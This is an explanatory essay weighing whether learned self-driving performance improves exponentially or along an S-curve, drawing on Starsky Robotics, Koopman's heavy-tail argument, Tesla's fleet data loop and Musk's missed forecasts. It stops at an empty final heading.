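# Does learned driving improve along an S-curve or an exponential?

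## The question and how driving performance is measured

Self-driving software steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle using data from its cameras and other sensors. For much of this task, engineers fit a large statistical model to examples of driving instead of writing a rule for every situation on the road. The model improves as they add examples, computing power and better methods.

Software that learns to drive might improve exponentially, by a constant factor in each equal period, as computer chips did for decades. Or it might follow an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. A system that fails once in a thousand miles is about ten doublings away from failing once in a million if progress is exponential, but it may never get there if progress follows an S-curve. People in the industry have believed both views. *Starsky Robotics co-founder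 on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) quotes Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, the head of a failed driverless-truck company, who recalled that in 2015 AI had seemed to follow "a Moore's Law Curve" and now thought that it followed an S-curve.

### Learning from examples

Supervised learning trains a model on examples paired with the right answer. In *Who Supervises the Supervisor?*, Horgan (2026) gives the example of a program that learns to tell ducks from geese. The program receives pictures that a person has labelled, fits one set of equations to each kind of bird, and adjusts the equations whenever it gets a new picture wrong.

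The same procedure teaches a car to detect pedestrians. A person draws a box around a pedestrian in a camera image and labels it. The model produces its own box and label, and the training program measures how far they differ from the person's, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many such corrections, the model can find pedestrians in images that nobody has labelled.

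Driving software has to detect what is around the car (perception) and decide where the car should go next (planning). Engineers can also train a model to plan, by using a human driver's path as the right answer. The model receives the scene at one moment and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and training adjusts the model to bring that path closer to the human's. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a data set in this form from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Each training example combines eight camera views and the car's last four seconds of movement with its actual path over the next five seconds. Some of the recordings come from human driving and some from Waymo's own software. Older designs train perception, prediction of other road users and planning as separate parts, while newer "end-to-end" designs train one model that goes from sensor data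 straight to a path.

A recorded path is a weaker right answer than a label on a pedestrian, because there may be several good paths and the recording holds only one. Behind a stopped van, for example, one good driver waits and another pulls around it. A small steering error can also put the car in a position that no careful human driver was ever in, so the training data contain nothing to copy. Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for plain imitation to handle complex driving. They had to add artificially disturbed examples and penalties for undesirable events before their model could drive a real car.

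### Edge cases and the long tail

Most driving is repetitive, so the training data soon include plenty of examples of it. An edge case is a situation so uncommon that the data contain few or no examples. The long tail is the set of all edge cases. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a meaningful share of driving.

Xu and colleagues used automatic rules to search 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for 11 categories of scene, including construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and debris such as animals or furniture. The rules picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which leaves 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter about four such miles. The examples include a flock of birds and a falling scooter, and any single kind of event is much rarer than the combined 0.03%.

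That figure depends on Waymo's selection rules, and other researchers define the long tail differently. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts anything outside the most common 80% of cases in a well-known public data set as long-tail. Lane changes qualify under this definition, and so does night driving, since 88% of the scenarios take place by day. A claim that a system "handles the long tail" therefore means little without a definition of the term.

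Pooling existing data sets does not solve the scarcity of rare scenes. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 commonly used driving data sets into a collection on the order of a million entries. Police officers, ships and geese were among the objects that rarely appeared, and the collection still had too few rare scenes, so the researchers turned to Waymo's data set for more.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

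Two cars can run similar software but leave the person inside with very different responsibilities. The industry usually takes its terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from 0 to 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, puts the main division between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the features only support a driver. The car may keep its lane and its distance at the same time, but the human is still driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals.

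From level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. At level 3, a human must still take the wheel when the system requests it, for instance at the end of a traffic jam. A level 4 vehicle, such as a local driverless taxi, never needs a human to take over, but it works only under limited conditions. A level 5 vehicle would drive everywhere in all conditions.

When measuring progress, it matters most whether a human sits behind the wheel, ready to correct mistakes. That person prevents many of the software's errors from becoming crashes, so a low crash rate reflects the performance of the human and the software together. A driverless car may receive remote assistance, which is advice from a distant human when the car asks for help, but nobody is at the wheel to correct its mistakes, so they show up as collisions or as a vehicle stuck in the road. California's permits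 also distinguish between the two cases. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to offer a commercial service, and a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles in each phase.

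### The two curves

Let M(t) be some measure of performance at time t, say the average number of miles between failures. Exponential improvement has the formula

M(t) = M0 · e^(rt)

where M0 is the value at the start and r is the growth rate. M doubles every 0.69/r years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), and the tenth doubling takes no longer than the first.

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

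M(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t0)))

Here K is the ceiling and t0 is the midpoint, at which M is half of K and rising fastest. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the logistic curve's shape by its growth rate, r · M · (1 − M/K). While M is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As M approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) treats the exponential as a special case of the logistic with an infinitely high ceiling.

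Suppose that two driving systems both start at about 100 miles between failures and at first double that distance every year. One has no upper limit, while the other can't exceed 100,000 miles.

| Year | Miles between failures, no ceiling | Miles between failures, ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 794 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,101 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 11,348 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 50,593 |

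After five years and a thirtyfold improvement, the logistic and exponential curves differ by 3%, far less than the noise in any count of rare failures. In general, the logistic curve lies below the matching exponential by the fraction M/K, so the gap becomes visible only once the system is a good part of the way to its ceiling.

Sandberg and colleagues show that early observations give a good estimate of an S-curve's growth rate but a very poor one of its ceiling, and that the reverse is true after the midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also reports an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when only early and middle observations are available. People who fit S-curves to unfinished data tend to place the bend close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite decades of premature forecasts that world oil production was about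 to peak, and a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the real number was already at least ten times that. These failures are a reason to distrust early announcements of a plateau, but not to assume that there is no plateau, since a long run of doublings fits a curve with a distant ceiling as well as it fits an exponential.

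A dispute over language models shows how hard it is to tell the two curves apart in real data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled human would take, and had found that this length grew exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same figures for 15 leading models and put its midpoint in June 2025, which had already passed. They also built a fuller statistical model from two S-curves, and its projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's series ran to May 2026 and still looks exponential, but it ends just before the two projections diverge. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and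 offer their curve as an alternative that the data do not rule out.

### Percentages, nines and miles

Even with perfect data, the shape of the curve depends on what is plotted. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so it must flatten as it nears that limit, even if failures keep becoming rarer. The average distance between failures has no such limit. If p is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, that distance is 1/(1 − p) miles, which grows without bound as p approaches 1.

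| Reliability per mile | Gain in percentage points | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 10,000 |

The three values are almost the same height on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but a passenger is ten times safer at each value than at the one before. Engineers call each tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine", after the extra 9 it adds to the percentage.

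An S-curve and an exponential can describe the same improvement. Suppose reliability per mile, p, follows a logistic curve with its ceiling at 100%, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t−t0))). Then the average number of miles per failure, 1/(1 − p), equals 1 + e^(r(t−t0)), which is exponential growth apart from the added 1. One observer could correctly report an S-curve after plotting the percentage, and another an exponential after plotting miles per failure.

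So the S-curve view of driving differs from the exponential view only if miles between failures itself levels off. That happens when some failures remain no matter how much developers train the system. For example, if reliability stalls at 99.99% per mile, the distance between failures stalls at 10,000 miles. Progress could also fall between the two curves. If each extra nine takes twice as long as the last (one year, then two, then four), the distance between failures keeps growing without a ceiling, but much more slowly than an exponential.

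### What counts as a failure

The number of miles between failures depends on what counts as a failure. Safety drivers take over more often than cars crash, and most crashes injure nobody, so the same car has different figures for takeovers, crashes and injuries, which may improve at different rates.

For years the most accessible public figure was the number of disengagements, when a human takes over from the driving software or the software hands over control. Companies testing in California had to report these every year. The California DMV announced the latest reports, covering the twelve months to November 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They also leave out the commercial services, which operate under deployment permits.

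The counts also combined malfunctions with precautionary takeovers. A safety driver who took over near a school just to be safe added a disengagement, and a company could lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that it dropped the requirement because disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under its new rules, adopted in April 2026, companies instead report system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the software from reliably doing its part of the driving and force the test driver to take over. They also report hard braking and driverless vehicles that become immobilized. These are better measures, but they do not continue the old series, so any long-term trend from California has a break in it.

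Driver takeovers remain the main source of data on cars that ordinary people own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses the average distance between disengagements that Tesla drivers report, and regards the time between failures as a valid measure in its own right. METR converts the average into the distance at which the chance of a failure reaches one half. If failures occur at a constant rate and are k miles apart on average, the chance of driving d miles without one is e^(−d/k), which falls to one half at d = 0.69k. With an average of 100 miles between failures, a driver has an even chance of going 69 miles without one. METR concedes that people may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, in which case the average partly reflects which roads they chose.

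### What Moore's law is

Moore's law, the standard example of exponential improvement, is an observed trend in the number of transistors on a computer chip. Gordon Moore first described it in 1965. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) gives it as a doubling every two years, a constant growth rate of 35% a year (r = 0.35 in the exponential formula).

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of research effort, fell by 6.8% a year. The curve stayed exponential because the industry raised its effort about as fast as the work got harder. Progress can therefore be exponential over time even when each step takes more effort than the last, as long as the effort keeps growing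 to match.

The industry also kept changing its methods, adopting new ways to print finer patterns on silicon and eventually new transistor shapes. Ge and colleagues help explain how such a succession can work by multiplying together several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints, one for each technique. They prove that the product grows exponentially up to the first midpoint, keeps rising at a gradually falling percentage rate as later techniques take over, and levels off after the last. By the same reasoning, supervised learning could flatten while driving software as a whole kept improving, provided other ways of learning arrived in time.

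## The case that progress flattens

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher set out the S-curve view on 19 March 2020, in a blog post announcing the closure of Starsky Robotics. He had co-founded the company in 2015 to run trucks with nobody inside. Software drove the trucks on the highway while remote drivers monitored them, and remote drivers drove them between the highway and the depot.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes its Final Bow* (2020) quotes the founder's list of the company's firsts. A Starsky vehicle did paid work without anyone at the wheel in 2016, and a truck made an unmanned run on a closed road in 2018 and drove unmanned on a live highway in 2019. According to Gizmodo, Starsky equipped three trucks, and its unmanned highway driving totaled nine miles in Florida. The company had raised about $21 million. FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*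 puts the funding of two rivals, TuSimple and Plus.ai, at about $298 million and $200 million.

### Seltz-Axmacher's argument

Seltz-Axmacher's case against supervised learning, as Crowe quotes it, begins with two difficulties that grow as a model improves. The first is that new edge cases become harder to find. Engineers improve a model with examples of its mistakes, and a better model makes fewer, so a test fleet must drive further to find each one. The second is that the data must be more accurate. He gives no reason for this in the quoted remarks, but labelling errors are a likely one. If annotators miss one pedestrian in a thousand, their labels are a poor test of a detector that should miss only one in ten thousand, because most disagreements between the detector and the labels will be the annotators' mistakes.

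He concluded that the cost of improving AI systems was growing exponentially, while their quality was not. Some competitors had software that could sometimes change lanes or drive on surface streets. FreightWaves quotes Seltz-Axmacher's estimate that going from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable took 10 to 1,000 times more work. A rich company could probably pay for ten times more work, but perhaps no company could pay for a thousand times more.

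Rising costs do not by themselves produce a ceiling, as the history of Moore's law shows. Suppose the first nine of reliability costs $10 million and each later nine costs three times as much as the one before. The sixth then costs $2.4 billion, and all six together cost $3.6 billion. A company with $21 million would stop after one nine and a company with $4 billion after six, because they ran out of money and not because they reached a limit of the method. Seltz-Axmacher's argument gives an S-curve over time only if spending stops keeping up with the rising costs, or if some failures remain no matter how much is spent.

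### The evidence from small teams

Seltz-Axmacher supported his view by comparing the sizes of engineering teams, in a passage that Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020) reproduces. Comma.ai, a driver-assistance company with 5 to 15 engineers, achieved performance "not wholly different" from that of Tesla's team of more than 100. Starsky, with 30 engineers, was one of three companies to have tested unmanned vehicles on public roads.

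If extra engineers add almost no performance, the larger team may have reached the flat part of the curve, or both products may still be immature. Both companies' systems relied on a supervising driver, and a small team can learn to handle the most common situations with few resources, especially when it can copy methods others have published.

The similarity may also come from a poor measure. If one car averages 1,000 miles between failures and another averages 10,000, the first has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-mile test drive without a failure, and the second about 99%. Most testers would see no difference between them, though the second is ten times as reliable. To show a plateau, Seltz-Axmacher would have needed failure counts for both systems over long distances on similar roads, preferably from several dates.

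The Starsky example mainly shows the value of a narrow task. Thirty engineers got a truck to drive nine miles of highway unmanned by leaving the harder roads to remote drivers. Larger teams trying to automate driving across whole cities could still have been improving quickly.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on the safety of self-driving cars, had already given a stronger reason to expect a plateau. He warned in a June 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (Safe Autonomy, 2018), that repeatedly driving until something fails and then fixing it might never make a vehicle acceptably safe if surprises follow a heavy-tailed, or long-tailed, distribution.

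In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) gave two examples. In each, a vehicle starts with one unsafe surprise per million miles and completes a billion miles of testing, which he equated to about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
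| Kinds seen during testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

The two vehicles have the same safety record before the test, and each meets about 1,000 surprises in the billion miles. The first vehicle meets the same hundred problems repeatedly, so fixing them removes most of the danger. The second meets almost a thousand different problems, and fixing all of them improves its record by 1%. Another billion miles would improve it by roughly another 1%. This improvement has no ceiling, but it is so slow that a company paying for the miles would experience it as a plateau.

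Other kinds of testing do not easily get around the problem. Koopman noted that closed courses and simulators test only situations engineers have thought of, so they miss edge cases, which are by nature unanticipated.

The examples assume that the tail is that heavy, but Koopman had not measured it, and the slide that introduces the distribution has a question mark after its name. The examples also assume that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A model that learned to slow down for any strange object after encountering a few would handle many kinds at once. Koopman accepted that generalizing from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations would help. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how well lessons from one surprise apply to others.

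Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that ordinary things can combine in ways a car wasn't trained on. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding one. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go, but with the worker it must wait until he turns the sign. Training data may contain many people, poles and stop signs without teaching the car this difference.

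Koopman also doubts that retraining reliably works. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He tentatively suggests that end-to-end models make sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain but bad habits harder to remove. He thinks catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if possible at all, and he regards the industry's use of remote assistants as an admission of defeat.

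Part of this case is circular. Koopman counts every driving mistake as an edge case unless faulty equipment caused it, reasoning that the system must have lacked enough training for that situation. By that definition, edge cases can't run out while cars still make mistakes, however rare the mistakes become. Cars can also improve steadily while still needing remote assistance, if they need it less and less often.

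News reports of stranded robotaxis are also ambiguous. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn more rare situations into regular problems. That would happen even if the software were improving. If the failure rate halves while the fleet grows tenfold, there are still five times as many incidents.

### Tesla's scale as a test

Koopman's argument allows that an enormous amount of driving could eventually cover the tail. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Tesla has tried this and failed. In her post of 28 December 2025, *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, she writes that Tesla had several years in an ideal position to show that enough data and training would produce software able to drive anywhere. She once expected this approach to work, but she judges that its progress was slow and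 incremental. So she infers that Waymo, which may never reach even 1% of Tesla's scale, is unlikely to do better.

A reader objected that Tesla had not run a clean test, because the computer in its current cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model no matter how much data Tesla collects. Bouchard answered that Tesla could put far more expensive computers in a few test cars, and that it would have every reason to show off the result if they drove much better. Her reply is fair, but a company might also decline to develop a special model for cars it can't sell. Her argument is also weaker because "slow" is her overall impression rather than a measured rate.

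Her main authority, Andrej Karpathy, does not quite support a plateau. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving software development from 2017 to 2022, and he agrees with Bouchard that the problem is far from solved. But he describes a "march of nines" in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, which would be a hundredfold to thousandfold improvement. Constant effort per nine contradicts Seltz-Axmacher's claim that costs grow exponentially. Developing a product can take a long time even if progress never slows, because the first impressive demonstration is many nines short of what a product needs.

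Bouchard treats Waymo's expansion as further evidence. Waymo's cars rely on remote help and detailed maps, and they drive only on approved streets. She strongly suspects, but has not confirmed, that engineers also tailor the system to each neighbourhood. The consultancy BCG estimates that starting commercial operations in a new US city takes up to two years and costs roughly $15 million to $30 million. If that figure stays constant, however, the total cost rises in proportion to the number of cities. Under exponential growth, each new city would cost much more than the last.

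### The company closures

People who expect a plateau often cite as evidence the many developers that have closed or sold their self-driving operations. Starsky is a poor example, even by the account of its founder, Seltz-Axmacher. He called supervised learning the industry's biggest problem, but he blamed Starsky's own failure on timing "more than anything else". He had designed the company to succeed without what he called true AI, and he still believed that a driverless truck could be built for limited uses.

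His other explanations concern money and customers. A $20 million funding round collapsed in November 2019, after disappointing stock offerings by other technology companies and during a long recession in trucking. Investors disliked Starsky's plan to operate the trucks itself, and he thought they would rather own a smaller business with a 90% profit margin than one five times larger with a 50% margin. He thought selling the technology to trucking companies was no better, because they were poor customers for technology.

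Investors also gave Starsky little credit for its safety work. Mind Matters' *Star self-driving truck firm shuts; AI not safe enough soon enough* (2020) quotes him as saying that safety engineering was nearly all the company did from September 2017 until its unmanned run in June 2019. Engineers repeatedly tested the system until it failed, then fixed the failure. Competitors who demonstrated impressive but unreliable features attracted more interest.

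Brad Templeton, who had advised Starsky before it began operating, replied in an article in *Forbes*. His short note introducing that article, *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (2020), lists the unmet promises of deep learning alongside the wishes of venture capitalists, the oddities of the trucking industry and a lack of appreciation for safety. He treats it as a separate question whether Seltz-Axmacher was right that nobody else would succeed soon.

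In 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG, killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber sold the unit to the developer Aurora in 2021. Schneier recounts in *NTSB Investigation of Fatal Driverless Car Accident* that federal investigators found the car could not recognize all pedestrians, a finding that supports the technical pessimists. The investigators also found that the safety operator had probably been watching streaming video, and they criticized the project's lax corporate governance.

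Argo AI may also have closed because of its business model. ABI Research's *Argo.ai Is a Canary in the Coal Mine for “Robotaxi or Bust”* interprets the closure as a warning to companies that rely entirely on driverless taxis. Selling driver assistance gives a company income while it develops driverless cars. Without that income, it needs its backers to keep funding it, and can run out of money even while its software is improving.

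Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, got much further. In 2023 California's regulators allowed it and Waymo to run around the clock across San Francisco. A commentator in Communications of the ACM objected that safety still depended too heavily on what the training data contained. Daily Innovation News' *Robotaxis* recounts that California suspended Cruise's driverless permit later that year after safety incidents. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. The incidents count against Cruise's technology, but the company also lost its permit and then its owner's support, and Waymo continued to run driverless taxis in the same city.

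These exits support the claim that driverless operation costs more than most companies can afford. They are much weaker evidence of a technical ceiling, because expensive competition forces out slower and poorer companies whether or not the leader is still improving.

### How the forecasts turned out

Seltz-Axmacher's first forecast was unclear. He wrote that "the most likely line of human equivalence is L3", which FreightWaves took to mean SAE Level 3, where the software drives but a human must take over on request. But an SAE level specifies who is responsible for the driving, not how well anyone drives. He was clearer in his practical conclusion that current technology would probably not match human drivers and that nobody should bet a business on "safe AI decision makers".

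Companies have since run commercial services beyond Level 3. Waymo had about 2,000 vehicles in its commercial fleet by August 2025, and Daily Innovation News reports that the Chinese company Baidu delivered 2.2 million fully driverless trips in the second quarter of that year. The forecast was therefore wrong about what companies would deploy. Judging whether the software drives as safely as a human requires crash records, of which Waymo has published the most. A defender of Seltz-Axmacher could reply that he was criticizing supervised learning, and that these services also depend on detailed maps, restricted areas and remote assistants.

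He also predicted that the remaining companies would lose momentum for two years, and that a few years with almost no investment would follow. The sale of Uber ATG and the closure of Argo fit the first prediction, but the second was wrong because investment continued. Bouchard, who shares much of his pessimism, counts four funding rounds at Waymo from 2020 to 2024 that raised billions of dollars from outside investors, and General Motors kept Cruise's robotaxi project going until the end of 2024.

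He ended his post hoping for another unmanned highway test in about five years. Other truck developers had shorter schedules. IEEE Spectrum's *This Year, Autonomous Trucks Will Take to the Road With No One on Board* describes TuSimple hauling freight with 40 autonomous trucks and names five competitors. Such plans show that Starsky's closure had not ended the field, though they don't prove that the technology worked.

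Koopman's forecasts are harder to score. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the technology would easily need 5 years, or perhaps 25, to mature. That range, which starts in 2028, is wide enough to fit either curve.

### What a plateau would look like

Slow deployment, expensive edge cases and failed companies are consistent with both views. But if a leading system keeps receiving more data and money, its miles between failures should take longer and longer to double, and finally stop rising, only if progress follows an S-curve. Testing this requires comparing results on the same kinds of road, because a company that expands into harder cities could report a flat average even while its software improved everywhere.

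If Koopman is right, a mature system should also meet mostly new kinds of problems, and fixing them should barely reduce the overall failure rate. If the same problems keep returning and fixing them sharply reduces failures, the system is closer to his example with only 100 kinds of surprise.

Another test is to compare teams, as Seltz-Axmacher does. If all developers are approaching the same ceiling, smaller ones should catch up with the leader in miles between failures, even if they started years later. If they all keep improving exponentially at similar rates, a leader that is ten times as reliable today should still be about ten times as reliable in several years.

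Operators could test for a plateau using their own remote assistance records. If progress flattens, requests for help per mile will stop falling while cars still need people to resolve unfamiliar scenes. A company that then doubles its driving will have to roughly double the time its remote staff spend answering calls.

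## The case that gains continue

People who expect self-driving software to keep improving disagree about how soon it will be good enough. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of the view that driving quality improves exponentially because the number of cars collecting data, the amount of data and the computing power for training all grow exponentially. Karpathy, Tesla's former head of self-driving software, argues that progress is steady but still has a long way to go.

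### Learning from customers' cars

The case for fast, continuing gains goes back to about 2015. In October of that year Tesla released Autopilot, which could steer its cars on highways under a driver's supervision. Fortune (2015) compared Tesla's cars to a Nest thermostat, which learns its owner's behaviour and gains new functions through software updates. A company that sold more cars would collect more data, and the data would improve every car it had already sold. The same month, Musk predicted that Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years.

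Karpathy made the argument in detail in April 2019, in a talk to investors preserved in the transcript *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*. He began by explaining that neural networks, which interpret camera images in Tesla's cars, need many examples to learn from. A person who has seen one picture of a Japanese spaniel can recognize others, but a network needs thousands, in different poses and lighting. Driving examples must be varied too. If most come from straight highways, the network may predict straight lane lines on a curving residential street.

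Karpathy agreed with Koopman that simulation misses situations engineers have not thought of. He had not known that a truck could carry a truck carrying another truck until he saw this in the fleet's data. He concluded that a company's rate of progress is proportional to how often its cars encounter rare situations, and that Tesla's cars encounter them far more often than any other company's.

Tesla's customers now drive about 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on, according to the car news site Carscoops. FSD is Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, and the driver must still supervise it. All the companies testing in California together logged a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, which Tesla's customers cover in about eight hours. At that rate, Tesla's customers would meet a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles about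 every three and a half days. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would meet it about once in 14 years.

Tesla's customers buy the cars and pay for the driving, which directly addresses Seltz-Axmacher's point about the rising cost of finding edge cases.

### The collection loop

Tesla's engineers can't label everything the cars record, so they need a way to find the useful parts. Karpathy calls this process the "data engine". He illustrated it with a network that mistook a car with a bicycle on its back for two road users.

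1. Tesla installs a trained network in customers' cars. A new network can first run in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions without controlling the car.
2. Software in the cars flags possible failures, for instance when the network is uncertain or the driver takes over.
3. Engineers pick a few images of the problem, such as the bicycle on the car, and have the fleet search for similar ones. Cars that find a match upload it.
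4. Annotators label the new images correctly, in this case as a single car.
5. Engineers add the images to the training data and retrain the network. They keep examples of the failure as tests, to check that they have fixed it.
6. Tesla installs the retrained network in the cars, and the cycle begins again.

A large fleet helps most with the third step. A Tesla patent application quoted by the electric-car news site Electrek describes one way to do it. A small classifier scores each scene from the network's intermediate results, and the score helps determine whether the car uploads the recording. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how engineers used such a search to find stop signs partly hidden from view. They trained a detector on the few examples they had, sent it to the fleet and received tens of thousands more.

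By 2021 Tesla had written 221 triggers for scenes worth collecting, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. After seven passes through the loop, the dataset for that year's new camera-only system held one million ten-second videos. Tesla's fleet, by then a million cars, drives that much in ten seconds. Engineers use only a tiny part of what the cars see, so the fleet's value lies in how many places they can search.

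Labelling is harder to scale. Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* reports that Tesla had 1,000 people labelling images and still could not label enough by hand. Software helped by carrying a label from one video frame to the next. For some tasks, the recording already contains the label. To teach the network to predict when another car will cut in, Tesla collected clips in which a car had moved into the lane ahead, then rewound them and marked that car as about to cut in. This produced about half a million labelled images without human annotators. Drivers also label the correct path through an intersection by steering along it.

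If a network needs thousands of examples of each new thing, as Karpathy's account suggests, the loop will work slowly for the rarest ones, even with Tesla's fleet. At 29 million miles a day, the cars would meet a once-in-100-million-mile situation about 106 times a year, so collecting a thousand examples would take more than nine years. The loop works best on problems like bicycles carried on cars, which are rare for one driver but common across a million drivers.

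### From more data to better driving

Exponential growth in data can produce exponential growth in reliability, depending on how the two are related. Suppose miles between failures double whenever the training data grow fourfold. Data that double every year grow fourfold in two years, so miles between failures double every two years. Reliability then grows more slowly than the data, but still exponentially. Waymo's researchers have reported a relation of this general kind between computing power and the errors of their driving models.

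The relation could break down if more data does not reduce some failures. The data could also stop growing exponentially, because the number of cars and drivers is limited. The fast version needs this growth to last only until the system is reliable enough for a driverless car.

Musk says the exponential improvement is already visible. On a January 2025 call with investors, reproduced in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025), he said people underrate FSD because "human intuition is linear". He compared drivers who had last tried it a year or two earlier to someone who meets a toddler and expects it to stay one. Tesla's chief financial officer said on the same call that the company had so far spent about $5 billion on AI equipment and infrastructure.

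Two weeks before the call, Musk had shared figures from a website where Tesla drivers report their trips, commenting, "This is what exponential improvement looks like". Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* that miles per critical intervention had risen from 85 to 724 on highways between two versions of the software, but only from 21 to 40 in cities.

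Two data points can't distinguish an exponential from any other rising curve. The older highway figure also included data from software that predated Tesla's switch from hand-written driving rules to an end-to-end network. Hetzner counted only from that switch and found the improvement much closer to linear. A single change of method can produce a large jump without improvement continuing at that rate. Electrek later reported that FSD's progress had stagnated.

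### Musk's forecasts

Musk has been forecasting full autonomy for more than a decade. The table gives some of his clearest predictions.

| Date of forecast | What Musk predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla in about three years | Missed |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without human control by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed; the first service opened in 2025 |
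| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than a human in 2021 | Missed |
| July 2023 | Driving better than a human by the end of 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid service in Austin in June 2025 with nobody in the car but passengers | Opened that month, with a safety monitor in the front seat |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in many US regions by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed |
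| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US by the end of 2026 | Open |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars, probably in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Open |

Some of Musk's narrower promises came true, or nearly did. In June 2025 a Tesla drove about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer with nobody inside, as he had said it would. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin opened on time but stayed small. In October 2025 Musk predicted it would have 500 cars by the end of the year, but Electrek counted about 30, still with safety monitors. Tesla has since begun driverless taxi rides in parts of Texas and Florida. Musk's latest date for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars is tentative. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026) quotes him as saying "I'm just guessing here".

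An essay from the investment firm Slow Ventures attributes the missed forecasts to Silicon Valley's habit of expecting exponential growth when progress usually follows an S-curve. But a forecaster can be right to expect exponential growth and still misjudge how much improvement is needed. If reliability doubles every year and a driverless car needs ten more doublings, someone who thinks three will be enough will predict its arrival seven years too early.

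The forecasts are therefore weak evidence against exponential growth, but they count against Musk's judgement of how much work remained. Since 2018 he has nearly always named the current year or the next one. He also had a commercial reason for optimism. When investors sued Tesla over such statements, the company argued that they were "corporate puffery", and a judge agreed in September 2024.

### Ten billion miles

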